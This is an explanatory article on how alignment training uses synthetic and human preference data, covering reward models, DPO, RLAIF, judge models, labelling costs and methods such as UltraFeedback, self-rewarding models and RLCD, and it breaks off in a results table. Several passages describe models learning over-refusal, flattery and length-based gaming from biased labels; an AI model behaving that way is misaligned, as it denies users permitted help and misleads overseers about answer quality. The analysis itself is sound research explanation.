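# Synthetic data for AI alignment: adversarial generation, rule-based generation and the cost of human feedback

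## How alignment training uses data

Alignment training aims to make a language model helpful, honest and safe to use. It follows a much larger stage in which the model learns to predict text. Alignment training uses examples of requests a user might make, good answers to them, and judgements about which of two answers is better. In 2022 people still supplied most of these examples, but language models now produce a large share of them. Synthetic data is the usual name for training data that a model has wholly or partly written, altered or labelled. It includes a question that a model invented, a human question with a model's answer, and a pair of answers that a model ranked. These can go wrong in quite different ways because each stage of training uses its data differently.

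### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first stage, uses only documents. Developers train a neural network on a vast body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised up to November 2026, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name, followed by stray dates and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, produces Bush's name and years in office, then stops.

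Supervised fine-tuning produces most of that change in format. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the data are now prompts paired with good answers. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss (the error that training reduces), so the model learns to imitate the answers, not the prompts. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe. For this stage, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers.

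Good answers are slow to write, and nobody can write down a formula for what makes an answer good, so comparisons between answers serve as a substitute. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* starts from this idea. For example, a user might ask which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. Answer A says to keep bleach away from ammonia and acids, and to get into fresh air after an accident. Answer B declines to discuss toxic gases. The prompt, the two answers and a label marking the better one make up one preference pair. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in this set could yield 6 to 36 pairs.

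A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to score answers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Suppose the reward model gives the helpful answer about cleaners 2.0 and the refusal 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the helpful answer 82% of the time. Lambert shows in *Reward Modeling* that adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual label. If the label is A, the loss is 0.20. If the label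 is B, the loss is 1.70, and the update raises the refusal's score and lowers the helpful answer's. A single score has to reflect everything a labeller might care about, including helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which are among the examples listed in *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook.

Reinforcement learning then needs only prompts as outside data. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 customer prompts here, with no human labels. They also subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. Without a constraint like this, the model can start producing kinds of answers for which the reward model's scores mean little. The answers in this stage are called on-policy data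 because the model being trained wrote them. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if a model supplies the preference labels. A program can often replace the reward model in mathematics and code by checking the answer, but it can't check judgments such as whether a reply about bleach struck the right balance.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the same preference pairs and drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective above has a known best solution for any given reward. Turned around, that solution expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

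r(answer) = β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term would take too much computation, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so the term cancels, leaving an ordinary loss on the pairs. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made answer A ten times as likely as it was and answer B half as likely. The implied score difference is 0.5 × (2.30 + 0.69), or 1.5, which again means an 82% preference for A. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

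DPO is much easier to run than the older reinforcement learning procedure, so it opened preference training to groups that could not manage that procedure. It also depends more on the pairs it is given, because the standard version samples nothing during training and sees only answers collected beforehand, possibly from other models. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as reinforcement learning on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, and one suspected cause is that DPO has too few on-policy answers, meaning answers from the model being trained. Projects still differ on where the answers should come from. Tülu 3 found that some answers in the pairs should come from the model being trained. Two later projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took every chosen answer from a large Qwen model and every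 rejected one from a tiny one, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than the source.

### The parts that a model can generate

In these datasets, a model can generate the prompt, the answer, the label, an explanation, or a whole document. The question about cleaners can involve all five.

Either a person or a model can write the prompt. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model write the user's side of each conversation after reading a randomly drawn persona description, to keep the requests varied. The risk with prompts is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those met in use. A school caretaker persona might well produce the question about cleaners, but it might not produce the version from somebody whose eyes already sting. Human-made data have the same problem. Ouyang and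 colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the FLAN model 78% of the time and to those of the T0 model 79% of the time. Such collections favour classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers.

The answer to a training prompt can come from a labeller, a stronger model or the model being trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the whole answer, including its tone and the length of any safety warning. In preference training, each pair contains a preferred answer and a rejected one, so a poor answer can be useful as the rejected one.

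A judge model can replace the person who labels answers. It is a language model prompted to compare, grade or filter answers, whereas a reward model learns its scores from labels, whether people or models made them. A developer can give the judge a specification, which is a written statement of how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. One rule might require the model to give safety information freely and withhold instructions for causing harm. Given that rule, a good judge picks answer A, but a judge that reacts to the words "toxic gas" picks B. A model trained on many labels like the second will decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

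An explanation records why response A is better than response B, or what is wrong with B. Models can use such critiques to revise answers, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of generating data from written principles. A rubric is similar, but it is a checklist for a single prompt. For a question about household chemicals, it might require that the answer name a dangerous combination, say what to do after exposure, and give no recipe. The last type of data is a whole document with no user in it, such as an invented magazine article about how an AI system handles questions on household chemicals. The model learns from it by predicting the text, as in pretraining.

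If a model writes the prompts and people keep labelling, the set of cases changes, perhaps for the worse, but a person still decides which answer is better in each case. If people write the prompts and a model labels the answers, the model makes that decision in every case. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits its data learns a score difference equal to the logarithm of the odds in the labels. If people choose the helpful answer over the refusal in 82 of 100 cases like the one about cleaners, the difference is about +1.5. If an over-cautious judge chooses the refusal in 90 of the same 100, the difference is about −2.2, and reinforcement learning will reward the model being trained for refusing. Another thousand prompts labelled by the same judge would only make the estimate of −2.2 more precise.

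Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* gives the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Banerjee and colleagues observed the low noise when they asked their judge, Qwen-3-32B, for 32 votes on every pair, in random order. On helpfulness, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority. A judge can be consistently over-cautious, however, and they add that consistency does not show agreement with people.

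The choice of prompts can bias a model even when every label is correct. If the only requests in the set that mention poison are malicious, correct labels will all favour refusal, and the model may over-refuse. Human labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller comparing the same two answers to a dangerous request could therefore properly give opposite labels in the two settings. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), auditors of human preference pairs need to know who the annotators were and how far they agreed, while auditors of synthetic answers need to look for bias in the model that wrote them.

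### From InstructGPT to the present mixture

People wrote the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT and ranked its outputs, and most of its prompts came from customers. In its announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had absorbed the preferences of its labellers and of the researchers who instructed them. OpenAI also warned that a model that follows instructions better may follow harmful ones better too, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. Much of the synthetic safety data produced since then addresses that problem.

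Constitutional AI appeared later the same year, and Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. Groups outside the big laboratories then copied the approach. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) fine-tuned a small model on mostly synthetic data containing 52,000 prompts, and UltraFeedback (2023) was the first prominent preference dataset to use a model as the judge. According to Lambert, GPT-4 and its peers were the first models reliable enough to generate or supervise training data, unlike those of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million fine-tuning examples, most of them synthetic, and a similar number of preference pairs.

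*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model fine-tuned on 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. The team used no teacher model of their own, but several of the datasets already contained answers by DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and others, so the model still learned from teachers indirectly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models, names DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 as the main sources of both the tasks and the worked solutions in its fine-tuning data. Both recipes mostly target capability. The Amazon mixture has categories for agents, chat, science, mathematics and code but none for safety, so its success provides little evidence about whether generated data suffice for alignment.

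Lambert judges that synthetic data have replaced human data more fully at some stages than at others. In supervised fine-tuning, they have largely replaced human-written answers, because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can, except on the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that synthetic preference labels perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, judge models do much of the scoring, but people still have to build the benchmarks and establish the correct answers.

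The middle verdict is the hardest to check because the laboratories publish little about their human data. The open evidence leans towards synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on either human or synthetic preference data and found that synthetic data matched or beat human data every time at equal cost. Human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, at more than ten times the largest synthetic budget. It never did so on summarisation. However, a judge model also scored these results, and the human check on the judge consisted of two of the paper's authors labelling 50 comparisons per task.

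## What human labels cost and how reliable they are

A model can compare two answers for less than a cent. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. This difference is much of the reason generated labels are appealing, but both figures are rough, and the human price varies greatly with the task. Price alone is also a poor guide to a label's value, because people and models make different kinds of mistakes.

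### What goes into the price

The most obvious cost of human labels is pay. On 5 December 2026, the median of the 3,262 rates advertised in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a live index of vacancies, was $50 an hour. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training data, reports an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Pay for similar work also varies widely between platforms. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $24 an hour at Volga Partners and $300 at Surge AI.

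Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors get 60–70% of what Mercor's customers spend, so an expert paid $90 an hour would cost the customer about $129 to $150 an hour. If the expert takes ten minutes to compare two legal memos, which is a guess, one label costs $21 to $25. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used crowdworkers, paid £9 (about $12) an hour, to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech. The labels cost $416 in total, or 8.3 cents each, which implies about 25 seconds per comment. Time per item can matter more than the hourly rate, since the legal expert's label costs at least 250 times as much as a crowdworker's while the expert's hourly pay is 7.5 times as high.

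The price per label doesn't include the time researchers spend recruiting and supervising labelers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured how well candidates spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The researchers then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

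Buyers pay for some labels they never use. Lambert describes a typical small contract as about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early data discarded while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. If a buyer paid $5 each for 100,000 comparisons and discarded a fifth of them, each remaining comparison would effectively cost $6.25. Delays can waste more money. Vendors book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, and preference data work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model being trained. A team whose model isn't ready in time may have to keep buying comparisons of answers it no longer cares about. Simple tasks take less time. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study within two days, though students working for course credit took several weeks.

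The number of human comparisons grew quickly after the first experiments. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used an OpenAI set of 92,000 human comparisons of summaries and two Anthropic sets of over 40,000 comparisons each, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its own model.

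In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described the cost of alignment as modest compared with pretraining. The reinforcement learning run for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for training GPT-3. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data has since become a larger expense than compute. They cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts spending across all data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year.

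These totals cover far more than preference labels. Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that a model attempts and is scored on. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year. The totals therefore don't show what a single comparison costs, or how much of the spending a judge model could eliminate.

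### Harm to the people who label

Labelling safety data can involve reading a lot of disturbing text. InstructGPT's labellers had to record whether an answer included sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or encouraged self-harm. Workers in Kenya for the outsourcing firm Sama had a harsher job, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023. OpenAI had hired Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for a filter that would detect such text. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set an hourly rate of $12.50. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said that the job had scarred them mentally. Sama stopped the work eight months early.

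The price per label doesn't account for the distress that reading disturbing material can cause workers. Reducing that distress may be the best argument for letting models label the most disturbing material, even where a model is no cheaper, although people still have to read some of it to check the labels.

Josh Dzieza's feature in *The Verge* is based on interviews with dozens of white-collar workers who produce training data. Longreads' summary describes this expert work as low-paying and precarious, with projects that draw on one profession and then move on to the next. Workers' income depends on finding tasks and meeting each platform's unexplained productivity measures, so a job advertised at $90 an hour may bring in very little over a month.

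### Human and model prices side by side

Lee and colleagues published the calculation behind the common claim that model labels are ten times cheaper. Their prompt for comparing two summaries contained 830 tokens on average, and the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. They ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, the cost was:

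2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The estimate for human labeling uses Google Cloud's text classification price of about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and its two summaries came to 304 words, so one label would cost $0.67. At these rates, OpenAI's 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $62,000 to label with people and $5,300 with GPT-4.

Both figures are estimates of what the labels would cost at list prices. The human labels in the experiments already existed, and the model labels came from Google's PaLM 2. The estimates leave out annotator training, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the judge.

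Model prices now vary more widely. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, and a model that researchers run themselves at no more than $0.25 per million. With the token counts from 2023, a comparison would cost 5.5 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, almost the same as with GPT-4, and less than 0.05 cents with the self-hosted model. But newer judges often reason at greater length. If GPT-5.2 Pro wrote 1,000 tokens before each verdict, its label would cost 37 cents, more than half the human price.

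| Source and task | Human label | Model label | Human price ÷ model price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: comparing two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 (GPT-4) | about 11 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*: hate speech in short comments | $0.083 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) | about 80 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*: sentiment, three annotations per text | £0.41 (about $0.55) | $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | about 1.5 |
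| The same task | £0.41 (about $0.55) | at most $0.0025 (self-hosted) | at least 220 |
| Lambert: preference data in general | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 (GPT-4o) | over 100 |

Only Lambert's row covers preference labels in general, and it is a rule of thumb. The other estimates are narrower, but they show that using a model as the judge can save a third of the cost or more than 99% of it, depending on which model is used and how much it writes.

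### How often people agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Random choices between two options would agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Expertise doesn't obviously raise agreement. The InstructGPT paper cites earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

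How wrong is a single label, then? Assume that every comparison has one right answer and that each labeller finds it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

This gives p of about 0.84. A majority vote of three such labellers would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the price. Ouyang and colleagues mostly bought one label per comparison "for cost reasons". This can be sensible, since the same money covers three times as many comparisons, but it doesn't show where labellers disagree.

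That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each comparison has one right answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) partially tests this assumption by re-annotating a set of comparisons that people had already verified. It reports that people working without language-model tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time on objective tasks and 76% on the others. People with such tools did better, mainly on the objective tasks. Some of the mismatches are therefore mistakes that a fact-check would catch, rather than differences of opinion.

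Other disagreement reflects differences in what people want. One labeller may prefer a brief warning about bleach, while another prefers a full account of first aid. *Lecture 8* lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question, but a majority vote treats it as noise. Ouyang and colleagues point out that when a text mainly affects a minority group, labels from people in that group should perhaps count for more.

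### More labels reduce noise but not bias

Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not shared ones. In an example with invented prices, a developer has $1,000 to find out what share of people prefer a short safety warning to a long one. The true answer is 50%. A human label costs $1 and a model label costs $0.01. The human labels come from a random sample of the target population, but the judge model is slightly biased toward long warnings, which shifts its result by 3 percentage points.

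The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays through chance alone. For a share p estimated from n independent labels it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 human labels it is √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. With 100,000 model labels it falls to 0.16 points. But the model's result centres on 47%, and the typical total error combines both parts:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

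The model's total error is √(3² + 0.16²), or about 3.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the human sample. The developer bought a hundred times as many labels from the model, but the error is nearly twice as large. About 278 unbiased human labels, costing $278, would have matched the model's accuracy, since 0.25 / 0.03² is about 278.

The result depends on the budget. With $100, the human sample has a standard error of 5 points and the model is the better buy. The two are equal at about $275. Above that, more spending keeps improving the human estimate but barely improves the model's. The narrow interval around the model's answer, 47% plus or minus 0.3, is also misleading because it makes the estimate look very accurate. The developer can't detect the model's error from its 100,000 labels alone and needs some trustworthy labels from elsewhere.

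Training a reward model is harder than estimating one percentage. A hundred times as many labels can cover a hundred times as many prompts, and a judge that is wrong about safety warnings may be perfectly good on poems or summaries. For many prompts, the benefit of the extra coverage could outweigh the harm from the bias. Human labels also carry less information than the same number of independent opinions. Ouyang and colleagues found that the comparisons from one ranking, 36 pairs when a person ranks nine answers, were so strongly correlated that shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. A thousand labels from four people have a similar weakness if each person has firm labeling habits.

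### When human labels are biased too

The example assumed that people have no bias, which is generous. Their best-documented bias is a preference for longer answers. In the summarisation experiment by Lee and colleagues, human raters preferred the model trained on human feedback to one that was only fine-tuned 73% of the time. Its summaries averaged 161 characters, against 132. The researchers fitted a statistical model of how the raters' choices varied with relative length, and estimated that the preference would drop to 61% for summaries of equal length. For helpful dialogue, the same correction lowered the preference by only 3 points, from 64% to 61%. A longer summary may contain more information, so not all of the 12-point drop should count as error, and Lee and colleagues call the correction imperfect. Even so, the drop is much larger than the 3 points that made the model fail in the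 example.

Lambert lists other habits that pass from labels into models, including a preference for flattery and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. Written instructions can also introduce habits. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. If so, hiring more labellers would not have helped, because everyone who followed the instructions would have pushed the model in the same direction.

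The choice of labellers also matters. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The second group, which had 77.3% agreement, came from the same vendors, so it tested whether the results held for similar workers, not for users worldwide.

Finally, a label sold as human may come from a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for generated text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Writing a summary takes longer than choosing between two answers, so these workers were probably more tempted to use a model than preference labellers would be, and the figure may not apply to preference labelling. A buyer who receives such labels pays the price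 of human work for labels that carry the bias of an unknown model.

Human bias changes the earlier calculation. If the 1,000 human labels are biased by 2 points, their total error rises to about 2.5 points, still below the model's 3.0. Once human bias exceeds roughly 2.6 points, the model's labels are more accurate as well as cheaper.

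## Preference labels produced by models

Cheap preference labels from a model judge are useful only if the judge's errors do little harm to the model trained on them. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training the same small model once on human labels and once on model labels. Around the same time, other groups tried grading several qualities separately, having a model judge its own answers, and building preference pairs without a judge. The judges of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so some of these results are out of date.

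### From two answers to a label

Labelling starts with a prompt and two sampled answers. Lee and colleagues took their pairs from existing human preference datasets, so the human and model labels covered the same answers. They labelled the pairs with PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for the task. The model received a task description, the text and the two answers, and wrote an explanation of which answer was better. The researchers then added this explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Response=", and recorded the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token.

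Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.48 and "2" a probability of 0.12, with the rest spread over other tokens. Ignoring the other tokens, answer A, shown first, gets 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12), or 0.80. The researchers then asked again with the answers swapped. If A gets 0.60 when shown second, its average is 0.70, which is used as a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

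The reward model learns from the soft label by minimising this loss:

loss = −0.70 · log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.30 · log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

With a soft label of 0.70, the loss is smallest when the score difference is log(0.70 / 0.30), about 0.85. With a hard label, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, so a single close call could push the scores far apart. Soft labels avoid this if the judge's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, but a judge that is confident in the wrong choice will still produce a label that strongly favors it.

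Lee and colleagues tried many prompts and measured how often the judge agreed with the human label. The best prompts reached 78.0% agreement on summaries, 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. The figure for summaries is probably too high, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human labeller had been very confident. Asking the judge for an explanation usually helped a little. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. The judge's size mattered more than any of these changes to the prompt. PaLM 2 Small agreed with people on 73.8% of the summary pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small on 62.7%.

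A developer can also skip the reward model and use the judge's score directly. One reason is that a reward model becomes less accurate as the model in training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The judge rates a single answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2 to 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The drawback is that the judge has to run on every answer during training. Lambert describes a more recent extension of AI feedback, rubric-based rewards, which allow reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

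### How RLAIF compared with RLHF

Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. Three human raters compared the results for each of about 2,000 test prompts. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the answers without ties. The table shows how often raters preferred the model named first and, where published, estimates for answers of equal length.

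| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over the fine-tuned model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over the fine-tuned model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with an Extra-Small judge over the fine-tuned model | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scoring by an Extra-Small judge over the fine-tuned model | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

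RLAIF and RLHF performed equally well on both tasks. For harmless dialogue, the raters marked each answer as harmless or harmful, since many answers were equally safe and hard to rank. They judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the fine-tuned model. This is the only clear win for model labels, but it is limited because refusals count as harmless, so a model could score well by over-refusing.

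The direct-scoring result for helpful dialogue is perhaps the most surprising, because the judge was the same checkpoint as the model at the start of training. The improvement therefore can't have come from copying a stronger model. Mixing human and model labels didn't improve on human labels alone. The model trained on both beat the fine-tuned model 71% of the time, against 74% for the one trained only on human labels, a difference small enough to be noise.

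Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained on human labels predicted other human labels more accurately than those trained on AI labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% to 67.8% on helpfulness. Yet the final models trained with them were no better. The researchers also compared two reward models trained on different sets of AI labels, and the less accurate one, at 74.2% against 77.9%, produced the better final model. Agreement with people is therefore only a rough guide to how useful a set of labels will be. A plausible reason is that random errors partly cancel out in training, while a consistent bias, such as favoring longer answers, does not.

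The experiment covered one family of models and fairly short texts. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but found no meaningful improvement from either kind of label after correcting for length.

### Grading several qualities separately

A label that says only which of two answers is better doesn't show whether that answer was more accurate or just followed the instructions more closely. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) therefore used GPT-4 to grade each answer from 1 to 5 on four separate qualities: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote answers. GPT-4 saw all four answers together, with a written description of each grade, and had to give reasons for its grades.

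The reward model was trained on the average of the four grades, which discards some of the information gained by grading them separately. An answer that scores 2 for truthfulness and 5 on the other three averages 4.25, so it ranks above an answer that scores 4 on all four. A developer who cares most about truth would need to give truthfulness more weight.

Separate grades still worked slightly better than one overall grade. A reward model trained on separate grades and existing human data predicted human preferences 71.0% of the time on average, against 69.9% for one that used overall grades instead. On WebGPT, a set of answers to search questions that neither model had trained on, the scores were 65.2% and 62.0%. Some of the difference may be because GPT-4 saw the four answers side by side when it gave separate grades, but saw one answer at a time when it gave overall grades.

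Three students also labelled 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 matched an individual student on 59.7% of pairs, about as often as the students matched each other. Averaged over three benchmarks, the win rates that GPT-4 and people gave the trained model were only 3 points apart, but the gaps on individual benchmarks were larger. On one, GPT-4 gave the model a 61.0% win rate where people gave it 46.3%, and on another it gave 57.1% where people gave 68.1%.

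Lambert credits UltraFeedback with starting the wave of DPO training in 2023. However, it has an obvious gap as alignment data, because Cui and colleagues deliberately added no conversations about safety. They warned that models trained on it could still behave badly under adversarial prompts.

### One model as writer and judge

The judges described so far stayed fixed while the other model learned. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the judge to improve as well, so they used one model both to write answers and to grade them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. A separate model then wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the model in training wrote four answers and gave each one three scores out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference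 pair. The team trained the next version on these pairs with DPO and ran this loop twice.

With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before the loop, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Agreement between the model's grades and human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the new training pairs contained hardly anything that looked like grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading, because grading is itself a matter of following instructions.

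The average answer also became 2.3 times as long. GPT-4 may rate long answers higher, as the trained model does, so some of the gain may not reflect better answers. Yuan and colleagues checked 50 prompts by hand and found the same ranking of models, but people also tend to prefer long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation. The method also depends heavily on the grading prompt. Before any training on grading examples, the model's rankings matched human rankings 65.1% of the time with one prompt and only 26.6% with another five-point prompt.

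Gains were small in mathematics, where a model can't reliably grade a solution it couldn't have written. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge individual steps of a solution. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a simpler version, in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. Training on that reward raises the probability of answers that were already likely. This could help when a model's typical answer doesn't reflect all it has learned, but it adds no new information about what people want.

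### Pairs built by construction

A model that can't recognise a bad answer can often still write one on request. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used this in *RLCD* to create preference labels without a judge. They gave a model the same conversation twice, once with a short note asking for a harmless reply and once with a note asking for a harmful one, and automatically labelled the first reply as preferred. They kept the wording of the two notes almost identical so that the replies would differ mainly in harmfulness.

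Ordinary AI labelling samples both answers from the same prompt, and they are often about equally good. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to spread a claim about someone and both sampled replies comply. The judge gives one of them a 58% chance of being better, so the label is mostly noise. Constructing pairs makes the labels more reliable but leaves out such close pairs.

RLCD's advantage over RLAIF depends on how good a judge the labelling model is. Yang and colleagues produced the data with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, and trained the smaller model in every case. With data from the smaller model, people scored the harmlessness of RLCD's answers at 5.62 and that of RLAIF's at 3.38, on a scale where the two scores add up to 9. With data from the larger model, the scores were 4.71 and 4.29. The researchers also had each model relabel RLCD's constructed pairs. On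 harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels 86% of the time when the smaller model did the relabelling, but 55% when the larger model did. For helpfulness and story outlines, training on the larger model's labels gave better results than training on the original ones.

A reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched human judgments of harmlessness only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The reward model trained on constructed pairs matched them 52.4% of the time, so the constructed labels were better but still not good. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, a 2024 follow-up to this approach, points out that the reply to the better prompt isn't always the better reply, and adds a score from the model itself.

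### Which routes hold up with stronger models

*BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, on several of these kinds of data with the same settings. Its own method covers the humanities and social sciences and starts from human-written web documents. For each document, Qwen3-30B-A3B writes an instruction that the document could answer, then writes its own answer. Every instruction then has a human text and a model text, and the team tried three ways of turning these into pairs.

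| Preference data for Qwen3-8B | Human-preference tasks | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.04 | 59.61 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.15 | 60.73 |
| Self-Rewarding, two rounds | 63.78 | 60.80 |
| Human text always preferred to model text | 60.53 | 60.29 |
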